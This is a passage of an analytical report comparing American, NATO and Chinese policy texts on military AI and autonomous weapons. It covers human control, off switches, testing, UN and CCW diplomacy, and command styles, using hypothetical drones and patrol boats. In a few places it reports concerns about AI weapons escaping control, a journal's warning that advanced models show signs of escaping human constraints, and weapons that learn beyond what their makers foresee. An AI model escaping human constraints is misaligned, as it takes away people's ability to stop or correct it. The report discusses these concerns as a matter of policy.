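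### Writers who expect machines to take over

Some Chinese writers expect control to pass to machines. In the 2021 column, Hong's opponent, Liang, predicted that uncrewed systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. PLA Daily did not say which of them was right and told readers that many questions remained open.

The fullest account of this view comes from Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's army. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, of which 132 discussed intelligentization. Some writers predicted that AI would first improve commanders' decisions, for example by finding similar battles in history, then draft entire operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning through to combat.

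This prediction rested on AI's high scores on professional exams and on AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and beat an earlier program that had learned partly from human games. On this view, AI might likewise learn to fight without studying human wars, and eventually only another AI could defeat it. But Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so success at Go is limited evidence about war. Other contributors in 2023 thought humans would remain supreme on the battlefield, at least until a "technological singularity" in which AI surpassed human intelligence.

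Speed gives militaries a reason to remove people even before then. Many of the writers in CNA's review expected AI to accelerate the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and some thought this would favor whoever struck first. Suppose software needs five seconds to find a target and prepare an attack, and an officer needs 60 seconds to approve it. Doubling the software's speed would save 2.5 seconds, while removing the officer would save a minute. A military that fears a first strike may want to save that minute, even though the officer may be the only person who could stop an attack on the wrong target.

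Takagi found that the PLA was "deeply aware" of AI's weaknesses, though some American experts argue that Chinese theorists overlook them. PLA writers discussed weapons that escape control, biased training data, unintended first strikes and models that give random answers outside their training. Takagi warns that military theories often fail when they rely too much on one technology, as when strategists in the 1920s expected bombers to win wars alone. He contrasts this with Germany, which defeated France in 1940 with fewer and worse tanks because it had a better idea of how to use them.

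Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could destabilize relations between rival powers, and at least one explicitly urged caution. They still generally favored developing AI weapons because they saw these weapons as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

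## What have the governments promised other states?

Directive 3000.09 and PLA Daily mainly address a government's own forces. Diplomatic papers address a foreign audience, and a rival can cite them if a government's weapons don't meet them. The United States and China have each issued such papers and have agreed to a few joint texts. NATO seldom takes part as an alliance because its members sign and vote separately. As of early December 2026, none of the texts described here is legally binding or provides for inspections.

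### What China asks of all countries

China's main statement is the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chinese diplomats also submitted it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

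The paper asks countries to keep improving the safety, reliability and controllability of AI. It also asks them to keep weapons under human control, make sure that people can halt those weapons at any time, and avoid immature technology that could do serious harm. Read literally, "at any time" rules out a homing missile that nobody can recall, and requires the desert drone to stop on command even while an enemy is jamming its radio link.

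But the paper does not define human control or specify how well a weapon must perform. It also recommends what countries in general should do and does not describe what the PLA does. If the PLA fielded a missile with no recall link, other governments could call China inconsistent but could not point to a specific pledge it had broken.

Later Chinese statements are no more precise. In one, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for AI to stay "secure, reliable, and controllable" and for a "people-centered approach" to its military use. The latest arms control white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), has a chapter titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields". A white paper sets out government policy for readers at home and abroad but creates no obligation that another country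 could enforce. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further than the diplomats usually do and warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

### Five features that make a weapon unacceptable

China has been much more specific about which autonomous weapons it would ban. In 2018 it proposed a list of five features, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. It repeated the list in a working paper for the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (CCW GGE, 2022), this time as the characteristics of "unacceptable" weapons. The table applies the list to two versions of the desert drone. Both search and attack by themselves, have frozen software, and are programmed to attack only tanks.

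| Feature | What it means | Drone with an off switch | Drone without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably not | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | Once it starts, nobody can stop it | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | No | No |
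| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No | No |

The off switch clearly removes the third feature and perhaps the second too, because an operator who can stop a weapon has some control over it. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, lacking one is enough to make it acceptable under the list. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US military academy at West Point, interprets the list this way.

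The 2022 paper does not quite settle whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. It says that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, which leaves room for others. But one characteristic alone cannot be enough, because lethality is on the list and every rifle would then be unacceptable. The 2018 version also called all five essential.

Under the cumulative reading, the drone stays outside the ban even without its off switch, because it does not kill indiscriminately and does not learn. The paper also does not require the operator to have enough time to press the switch, or the command to get through jamming. A drone that mistakes tractors for tanks in fog could destroy several before anyone reacted and still not be classed as unacceptable.

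China would regulate the remaining weapons instead of banning them. The 2022 paper describes acceptable weapons as reliable, always under human control, and able to be suspended by people at any time. The drone without an off switch doesn't fit the paper's description of an acceptable weapon, but it doesn't meet its definition of an unacceptable one either, so the paper doesn't specify what should happen to it. According to the Lieber Institute, China's approach allows autonomy in any weapon that lacks even one of the five features, provided that human involvement is "appropriate", a term the American standard also relies on.

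Probably no military would want a weapon with all five features. A commander has no use for a machine that kills indiscriminately and may turn on its own side, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore support a treaty banning such weapons and give up very little. However, a narrow ban is easier to agree on than a broad one, and the fifth feature covers a danger that most texts on autonomous weapons leave out, which is that a weapon could learn to do things its makers did not foresee. The ban might matter more if learning weapons become common, but it would still apply only to those that are also indiscriminate and unstoppable.

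### The American declaration

The United States asked other countries to adopt rules much like its own. It launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and released a revised text that November. The Declaration contains ten measures, several of which closely follow the Defense Department's AI principles.

Under the testing measure, states should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance". As in the American principles, the tests cover "well-defined uses" and continue for as long as the system is in use. States should also check, for instance by monitoring, that a system that keeps learning has not lost its critical safety features. Each state defines the uses, so it also decides which conditions the tests cover.

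Under another measure, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. They should also be able to respond when a system misbehaves, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it. Because deactivation is only an example, as in NATO's governability principle, a state could comply without an off switch.

The Declaration lists measures that states "should" take, but it also says that endorsing states "will" carry out those measures, make their support public, release "appropriate" information about how they are carrying them out, and keep talking to one another. Each state reports on itself and decides what information is appropriate, so there is no minimum it must disclose. The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups, including one on assurance. Such meetings can spread good testing practice among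 countries that want it, but they cannot show whether a government has skipped its tests.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the revised text by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The total reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and nearly 60 by the end of 2024. Most NATO members have endorsed the Declaration, but China and Russia have not, so the United States and its main rivals have made no promises to each other through it.

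The November revision also dropped the February version's request that states keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn from the Declaration, but shows little sign of promoting it. In November 2025 American diplomats explained a vote against a UN resolution on military AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* called the country the "gold standard" for military AI and cited the Defense Department's autonomy policy and its 2020 ethical principles. It did not mention the Declaration, although it welcomed work with other nations outside the UN, which is what the Declaration was for. The government was still using the 2020 principles as a credential abroad about two months before Hegseth's memo of January 2026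 left them out.

Because the Declaration is not a treaty, it has no formal procedure for leaving. A government that loses interest can stop holding meetings and releasing information.

### Three summits, fewer signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. Each has ended with a text that countries could endorse.

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
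|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

The 2023 text is the only one that both the United States and China endorsed, and it is the least demanding. It warns that adopting AI too slowly may put a military at a disadvantage, while adopting it without enough research, testing and assurance may cause inadvertent harm. Armed forces could accept both warnings without changing what they do. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* called it "modest" and reported complaints from academics and human rights experts that it did not deal with AI-guided drones.

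The Seoul text went further, calling for safeguards against malfunctions, appropriate human involvement in the development and use of military AI, and human control over nuclear weapons decisions. China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the text. The Spanish text had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and robust testing. It encouraged governments to share information about their national oversight, but only when consistent with national security.

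Between 2023 and 2026, the texts became more specific, which makes them harder to endorse, and the US government became more hostile to international rules on AI. The table does not show how much each change contributed to the decline in endorsements. The American change cannot explain all of it, because China had already dropped out in 2024, when the United States was still taking part. None of the three summits set up a body to check what countries did afterward.

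### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was China's first such commitment with the United States. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022. Biden and Xi also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

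The two leaders did not sign an agreement. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and neither account defined "control" or provided a way to check it. The wording covers only the decision itself. An early-warning system that uses AI could misidentify a satellite launch as a missile attack and leave a president believing there were six minutes to respond. A human would still decide, as the two leaders promised, but based on a false warning. The American commitment of 2022 was wider because it covered actions critical to "informing" and carrying out the president's decision.

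The Lima statement was probably easy to make, since neither leader would want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without them. It still has some value because each side learned that the other was willing to publicly rule out one use of AI, and a government that later automated its launch decisions would be contradicting what its own leader had said. The statement does not legally bind Biden's successor, but neither government appears to have renounced it.

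The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement. Their contacts in 2026 do not appear to have produced a joint text on military AI either, so the Lima statement remains the most specific thing they have said together on the subject.

The UN General Assembly later asked for more than Biden and Xi had promised. Its 2025 resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). This would cover the faulty early-warning system if it were part of such a network. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The resolution is only a recommendation, and it provides no inspectors to check compliance.

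Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) that the United States and Russia had voted against the resolution in committee. The US vote suggests that Washington was unwilling, at least through the UN, to extend its promise from the decision itself to the systems behind it. It does not necessarily indicate support for automated launches, because a government may object to the forum or to the scope of the demand.

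### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly has also voted on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. These resolutions mainly call for discussion, and none sets a standard for reliability.

The resolution on military AI asks states to address its opportunities and risks, including the technical ones. The United States voted for a similar text in 2024, but in the November 2025 committee vote it joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting no, while 166 countries voted yes. American diplomats said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The resolution contained little control, and its main practical step, according to Klare, was a three-day meeting.

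That meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many participants worried that AI was speeding up decisions in combat and leaving less time for human judgment. They discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia's representative opposed any binding measure. The participants reached no consensus on measures, but largely agreed to keep talking.

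China, by contrast, abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023, as Computer Weekly reported, and again in 2024, when only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists 15 abstentions in the 2024 vote, including those of six NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye. All six border Russia or lie across the Black Sea from it, and they may want autonomous weapons for their own defense. Although NATO's members share principles on military AI, they did not take a common position on new rules. In 2025 the resolution passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

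The choice of forum helps explain why China has abstained in the General Assembly even though it says it wants a treaty. The Assembly decides by majority vote, whereas the weapons convention decides by consensus, so a single country can block an outcome there. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the convention's members calls the convention "irreplaceable" and a "crucial platform" for talks on autonomous weapons. China can argue that rules work only if the major military powers accept them, which consensus ensures. Consensus also lets China block any definition much wider than its own.

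The United States has also been inconsistent about which forums it supports. In 2025 it told the UN that it preferred to work on military AI elsewhere, but a few months later it declined to endorse the text of the Spanish summit, which was held outside the UN.

### Two more years of talks on a treaty

The convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) made some progress on definitions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The desert drone would fit this description with or without an off switch, so the draft is far broader than China's five features and fairly close to the US definition.

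The group's consensus on the description means that China did not block it. But the description only sets which weapons the talks cover, so China could accept it and still argue that a ban should apply to the few weapons that meet all of China's five criteria. The draft also records that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

On 5 September 2026, after talks led by the Netherlands, the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said 128 countries had accepted it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

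The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a treaty mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count of 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent. Neither report lists China among the countries that blocked the mandate.

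The members agreed on a compromise: the expert group will draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for "meaningful human control", the phrase the United States rejects.

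Even a binding protocol might not bind the countries that matter most, because each protocol to the convention applies only to the states that join it. The convention also has no inspectorate. The drafters have not settled the instrument's content, so it is too early to know whether they will require an off switch, set any standard for testing or ask governments to show each other the results.

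## Do the American, NATO and Chinese texts ask for the same thing?

The American, NATO and Chinese texts agree that military AI should do what its makers intended and that people should be able to step in when it doesn't. They differ more in the details, as the table shows. Since the PLA has published no principles, the Chinese column combines several kinds of text. "Glossary" means the 2024 definitions from CISS, and "government" means papers Chinese diplomats submitted to the weapons convention in 2021 and 2022.

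| Requirement | United States | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as specified | Testing within "explicit, well-defined uses" | Testing within "explicit, well-defined use cases" | Glossary: AI achieves its intended goals |
| Working under attack or in new conditions | Robustness, even outside intended conditions; resilience to spoofing | Robustness within the use cases; protection from sabotage | Glossary: works "under various conditions", with some resistance to attack and a fallback |
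| Detecting unintended behavior | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences | Same | Glossary: people can predict, supervise and evaluate AI |
| Stopping the system | Ability to disengage or deactivate it | Ability "to take steps", such as deactivation | Glossary: ability to suspend or terminate; government: at any time |
| Human judgment over force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" in all uses of AI | Government: human control; PLA Daily: commanders decide |
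| Record-keeping | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | Reviewable methods, sources and procedures | Glossary: records of data, processing and outputs |
| Bias | Steps to minimize unintended bias; no "ideological bias" | Steps to minimize unintended bias, including in data sets | Glossary: "fairness", without a definition |
| Legality | Legal review of weapons | Compliance with national and international law | Government: compliance with the law of war |
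| Control over suppliers | No company or adversary can disable military AI | Access to "vital components" | Commentators: domestic ownership of key technology |
| Status of the text | Principles (2020), directive (2023) and NSPM-11 (2026), all in force | Political commitment (2021, revised 2024), in force | No published PLA policy; none of these texts is known to bind the PLA |

Some entries that look similar differ in substance. The American rules on records mostly concern how engineers built a system, whereas CISS also wants a record of what the system does. If the desert drone attacked a tractor, the American documents might show which training images had caused the error. The CISS record would show the software's output just before the attack. The US directive also provides for data collection after fielding, but leaves the standards to the director of operational test and evaluation.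 CISS adds that transparency must not harm national interests, so foreign investigators would probably never see the Chinese record.

"Bias" has at least two meanings in these texts. NATO is concerned with bias against people because of traits such as gender or ethnicity. In NSPM-11, the White House prohibited AI that would "embed ideological bias", a concern mainly about language models. Suppose camera software mistakes men of one ethnic group for fighters more often than it does other men. NATO's principle and the Defense Department's 2020 principle would clearly cover fixing this, but the NSPM-11 rule may not.

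All three sides promise to obey the law of war, but they may not be equally able to check that they do. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) noted that the PLA had no career path directly comparable to the one for American military lawyers. Some Chinese officers wanted to bring legal experts into the chain of command.

### The common core

The two main requirements the texts share are tested performance and a human ability to intervene. The evidence for the second is stronger on the Chinese side, because both the government and CISS explicitly say that people should be able to stop AI weapons.

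The Chinese texts are vaguer about testing. CISS includes "verification and validation" in its description of an AI system's life cycle, and the specialists Bresnick studied wanted more and better tests. But Kania found in 2020 that the PLA had released no public policy on how it tests weapons. Part of the overlap therefore comes from what Chinese experts recommend, whereas the United States and NATO have adopted both requirements as policy.

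### Patrol boats that lose their radio link

A navy might guard a port with four armed, uncrewed patrol boats. In 2018 a Chinese state shipbuilder displayed such a boat, the JARI, which it reportedly designed for the PLA's navy and for export, according to Kania. In this example, the target profile in the boats' software is a missile boat of a certain length with a certain type of radar.

One night the boats lose their radio link, perhaps because of jamming. An hour later, one of them detects a vessel that matches the profile. It could be an enemy missile boat or a neutral country's coast guard ship with the same hull and radar. May the patrol boat fire?

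Under the US Department of Defense's directive, the answer depends on how the navy designed the boats and what officials approved them to do.

- *Semi-autonomous boats* may attack only what an operator has selected. A boat could finish an attack on a flotilla that the operator had picked before the link failed, but it could not fire at a newcomer just because it matched the profile.
- *Autonomous boats that have passed the senior reviews* may fire without a link if the attack fits the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it doesn't, the boat must end the engagement, because it has no radio to ask an operator.
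- *Operator-supervised boats* may have skipped the senior reviews, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. Once the link fails, nobody can supervise them. The directive does not specify whether the exemption then lapses. But a supervised weapon must by definition let an operator intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, so the safer reading is that the boats should hold their fire.

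The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for a lost link, though they don't have to make the boats stop when it happens. The governable principle is harder to satisfy while the link is down, because nobody ashore can deactivate a boat that acts in unintended ways. An automatic shutoff might solve this, but only if the boat could detect its own error.

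NATO's principles leave most of the decision to the country that owns the boats. The owner must test them without a radio link only if their use case includes operating without one. It must be able to "take steps" if a boat misbehaves, which could mean keeping the other three in port. Someone must be clearly responsible for the attack, but the principles do not require anyone to approve it beforehand.

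When the link fails, the boats no longer meet the Chinese government's 2022 description of acceptable weapons, because people cannot intervene. They do not meet its description of "unacceptable" weapons either, because they look for one kind of vessel, do not learn, and will stop on command once the radio works again. The desert drone without an off switch also fits neither description.

CISS understands "meaningful human control" to include human confirmation just before a strike, so a navy using this standard would have the boats hold their fire. CISS also expects a reliable system to have a fallback for severe problems, such as returning to port. But the PLA Daily contributor who wanted humans to plan and AI to execute might accept the attack, because people had already chosen the patrol area and the target profile.

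If the boats hold fire when jammed, an enemy could use a jammer to get past them, just as the tanks could stop the drone swarm by scattering.

### Policy and commentary

An American commander who used semi-autonomous boats to hunt for new targets without approval would be breaking a Defense Department directive. Kania found no known PLA equivalent to that directive, so a PLA commander who did the same would contradict CISS and some PLA Daily columns but would not be breaking any rule that outsiders know of.

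The PLA may well have secret rules as detailed as the American ones. Comparing the directive with a Chinese glossary therefore shows more about what each country publishes than about how strictly each controls its weapons. A fairer comparison would be between the directive and the PLA's internal regulations, or between Chinese and American journal articles.

The governments' diplomatic statements are easier to compare. China's 2021 paper is stricter about stopping weapons than the American-led Political Declaration, but the Declaration is more specific about testing.

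### An operator's, a commander's or a party's control

The texts also differ on who should have control. The American directive requires controls that trained operators can understand, and repeatedly mentions "commanders and operators" together. For the patrol boats, control might mean a stop button at a console for the operator, and boats that follow the patrol plan for the commander, even if the operator would have preferred another plan.

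NSPM-11 puts more emphasis on the levels above the operator. It says the rewritten directive should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and defines that chain as the succession of individuals through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". A boat could respect this chain by carrying out a lawful order from above, even if its local operator could not stop it.

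CISS wants a human to have final responsibility but does not specify which human. In its entry on the chain of command, it explains that the closest Chinese term is "command relationship", a line of authority from the top of the command structure down to the basic combat unit.

Kania suggests that Chinese leaders may be reluctant to give up control to individual people, "let alone machines", because they fear losing the Communist Party's "absolute command". To keep that command, the Party would want a local officer to be able to stop the boats but not to send them to attack without its approval. This is Kania's inference about what the leaders want, and the CISS glossary does not mention the Party's role.

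### Who can switch off a rival's AI

Recent American and Chinese thinking may be closest on suppliers. The Chinese goal of "independent and controllable" technology (*zizhu kekong*) and NSPM-11's rule on suppliers are both meant to keep outsiders from deciding whether a country's weapons work.

The two governments worry about different outsiders. The American rule followed the dispute with Anthropic, an American company. In early 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reported that Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and that the dispute was in federal court by September. China worries more about foreign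 chips. Kania describes semiconductors, especially specialized AI chips, as a critical weakness that Chinese leaders are spending heavily to overcome.

The remedies also differ. The United States relies mainly on contracts and on having several suppliers. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. China's remedy is to make the technology at home. NSPM-11 comes closer to this when it calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". NATO's 2024 strategy promises only to cooperate with industry to help members "safeguard access to vital components".

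This kind of control is rivalrous, meaning that when one side gains some, the other loses some. If the PLA depends on foreign chips, the supplying countries can slow it down by stopping sales. Once Chinese factories can make equally good chips, the PLA has a secure supply and those countries lose their leverage. Similarly, each navy wants its patrol boats to resist the other's jammers and its jammers to stop the other's boats, but they cannot both fully succeed.

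Rival navies can both benefit from preventing accidents. If both navies' boats can recognize a coast guard ship and leave it alone, neither navy loses a military advantage, and both avoid a crisis they don't want. However, software that recognizes coast guard ships may also be better at finding warships, so control that prevents accidents can overlap with control that provides a military advantage.

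The word "reliable" covers both avoiding mistakes and resisting attack. NATO puts protection from interference and sabotage under its reliability principle, and CISS includes resistance to malicious attacks in its definition of reliability. A rival would be glad if a navy's AI-controlled boats stopped mistaking neutral ships for enemies in fog, but not if they became harder to jam. Two governments that both say they want reliable AI may therefore agree on only part of what that means.

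### Do the shared words come from translation?

The texts may look alike only because translators chose the same English words, or because Chinese authors were summarizing Western texts. There is some evidence for both explanations.

How closely the Chinese terms resemble the American ones depends on the translator's choice of words. CISS's English text draws on China's 2022 working paper in two entries. In one, acceptable weapons are "controllably used", and in the other, weapons should be "manageable". If translators had always chosen "manageable", fewer people would notice a likeness to the American "controllability", even though the Chinese requirements would be the same. Comparing actions is therefore better than comparing labels, because the power to "suspend or terminate" a system means much the same thing in either language.

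Chinese authors also follow American policy closely. Fudan University's summary of NSPM-11, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), appeared on 24 June, less than three weeks after President Trump signed the memorandum. CISS seems to have written some entries, such as "meaningful human control", to explain foreign terms, and it gives the nearest Chinese equivalents for "chain of command" and "decision point". CISS takes its description of the AI life cycle from an international standard, so some of the similarity may have a source that is neither American nor Chinese.

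But the objection does not explain everything. By 2011, a year before the first version of the US directive, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, according to Kania. Chinese military writers also tend to discuss "intelligentized" weapons more often than "autonomous" ones. China's five features of an unacceptable weapon are not a copy of the American definition either.

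NATO took much of its text from the Defense Department, but this does not show that its members disagree with what they adopted. Who uses the words matters more than whether they were borrowed. An academic who summarizes an American memo may not endorse it, whereas the Chinese government took a public position when it told other states that weapons should stay under human control.

A shared language does not guarantee a shared meaning either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several English phrases for the human role. Britain's rules for military AI call for "appropriate human oversight", while a related British policy uses "meaningful human control" and explains it as "context-appropriate human involvement". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

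## Does a military's style of command change the control it wants over AI?

The American, NATO and Chinese texts agree that people should be able to intervene in military AI, but give little detail about which people. Armies already differ in who makes decisions. Western armies teach mission command, in which superiors state the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it. The Chinese Communist Party controls the PLA through party committees and political officers. Because of this difference, some analysts expect the PLA to control AI more tightly than Western armies do, while others expect it to automate more.

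### Mission command

The idea came from Prussia. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of its general staff in 1857, thought no plan could be trusted far beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to state the objective and leave the tactics to commanders on the spot.

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) gives a modern version. It argues on practical grounds that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, and that junior leaders often understand their part of it better than headquarters does. One of its examples is an 1864 letter in which General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up an enemy army and left him "free to execute it" in his own way.

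The central tool is the "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. When orders no longer make sense, subordinates act on the intent without waiting for new orders.

Commanders should give more of this freedom to people who have shown competence and whose judgment they trust, and less when an operation needs close timing or the legal position is unclear. They can delegate authority but not responsibility. The manual also implements a NATO standardization agreement on the command of allied land forces, so its approach has to fit with how allies work.

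In practice, command is often more centralized. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, published before the 2019 manual, General Stephen Townsend admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders said that years of mandatory training had deprived junior leaders of the chance to lead.

### Party control

In *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024), Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel, describes a much stricter system, in which a PLA unit's commander and political commissar are formally equals. In practice the commissar tends to dominate, because commissars control promotions and awards and keep the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. Xi Jinping told a meeting of commissars in 2013 that the PLA must "unswervingly support the party".

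Political officers serve in every unit from the company upward, according to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper. They manage morale and discipline, and share responsibility with commanders for keeping operations in line with Party directives. Party committees, or Party branches in the smallest units, give the Party a formal organization alongside the military one.

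The PLA's commissar system resembles the early Soviet one. After the Russian Revolution, the Red Army needed the skills of former tsarist officers but did not trust their politics, so commissars watched them and approved their orders. The Soviet army later reduced its commissars' power over operations, while the PLA kept the commissars' role of monitoring officers.

Junior leaders in the PLA have traditionally had little authority. Small Wars Journal notes that officers long kept tactical leadership to themselves, partly to preserve political control, while enlisted personnel supervised routine tasks. RAND's *Command and Control in U.S. Naval Competition with China* (2020) finds a similar contrast at sea, and suggests that "control and command" would be a better name for the Chinese navy's approach.

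### The "five incapables"

The PLA openly criticizes its own commanders. Since 2015, official media have repeated that "some" officers cannot:

- judge a situation
- understand the intentions of higher authorities
- make operational decisions
- deploy troops
- deal with the unexpected

An officer with the weaknesses known as the "five incapables" (*wuge buhui*, 五个不会) could not practice mission command, which depends on understanding a superior's intent and adapting when the plan fails.

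*The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) reports that the slogan had appeared in 163 PLA Daily articles by the end of 2018. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, considers such slogans sincere because they mostly appear in Chinese for the PLA's own personnel, who study them in political training. The Central Military Commission's chairmen often use them too, which Blasko takes as a sign of approval from the top. The Pentagon likewise wrote in 2023 that the self-criticisms "represent genuine anxieties", according to the Taipei Times (2023).

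Another slogan, the "three whethers", refers to whether the PLA can maintain the Party's absolute leadership, whether it can win, and whether its commanders are competent. It appeared in only 27 articles. Blasko left out several other slogans about politics and ideology, so the low count does not mean that the Party worries less about loyalty than about skill.

The slogans also give the PLA a reason to train, and in 2016 it designed 17 large exercises specifically to fix the five incapables. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes changes to the National Defense University's curriculum and a surge in realistic training against specialized opposing forces. PLA writers still say the problem has not been "fully resolved", but Kania warns against dismissing a decade of progress.

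### Can the PLA adopt mission command?

In 2022, four Chinese officers published an article on mission command in *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading journal of doctrine. They traced the idea through more than a century of American manuals and implied that the PLA should study and perhaps adopt it. They also quoted Engels, Mao and Xi, which Wortzel interprets as protection against accusations of promoting a Western idea.

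Wortzel doubts they will succeed. Wortzel argues that when Xi calls for innovation, he means new weapons and ways to control them, not officers who interpret their orders creatively. Wortzel expects PLA personnel to follow orders from the center and depend increasingly on automated decisions.

In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future US-China Conflict* (2026), RAND researchers Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues expect adoption to be "uneven and incomplete". They think senior leaders might embrace the concept while mid-level commanders still distrust their subordinates. Senior commanders might then use more "skip-echelon command", bypassing intermediate levels to give orders directly to lower units. Some units might perform well while others exceed their authority in a crisis. Even if Beijing fully embraced mission command, friction between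 commanders and political officers would still slow decisions, and micromanagement could leave frontline units with autonomy "in name only".

Kania finds the PLA more adaptable. It centralizes strategy and the coordination of joint operations, but it also wants frontline commanders to use "subjective initiative". Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga made a related point in Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), saying that Chinese advocates of mission command would argue that Beijing can decentralize execution and still keep tight Party control "when it matters". The two systems therefore differ in degree, especially since Western armies do not fully follow their own doctrine.

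### Tools that a junior leader can override

Suppose an infantry company has the desert drone that looks for tanks. The captain controls the drone over one radio link and communicates with headquarters over another. How might each style of command change what the army wants from the drone?

One argument is that mission command requires tools that junior leaders can trust and override themselves. If a captain sees a drone turning toward a tractor but only headquarters can stop it, the captain has to call and explain, and the drone may attack before anyone answers. The same delay could let tanks escape while headquarters considers a new search area.

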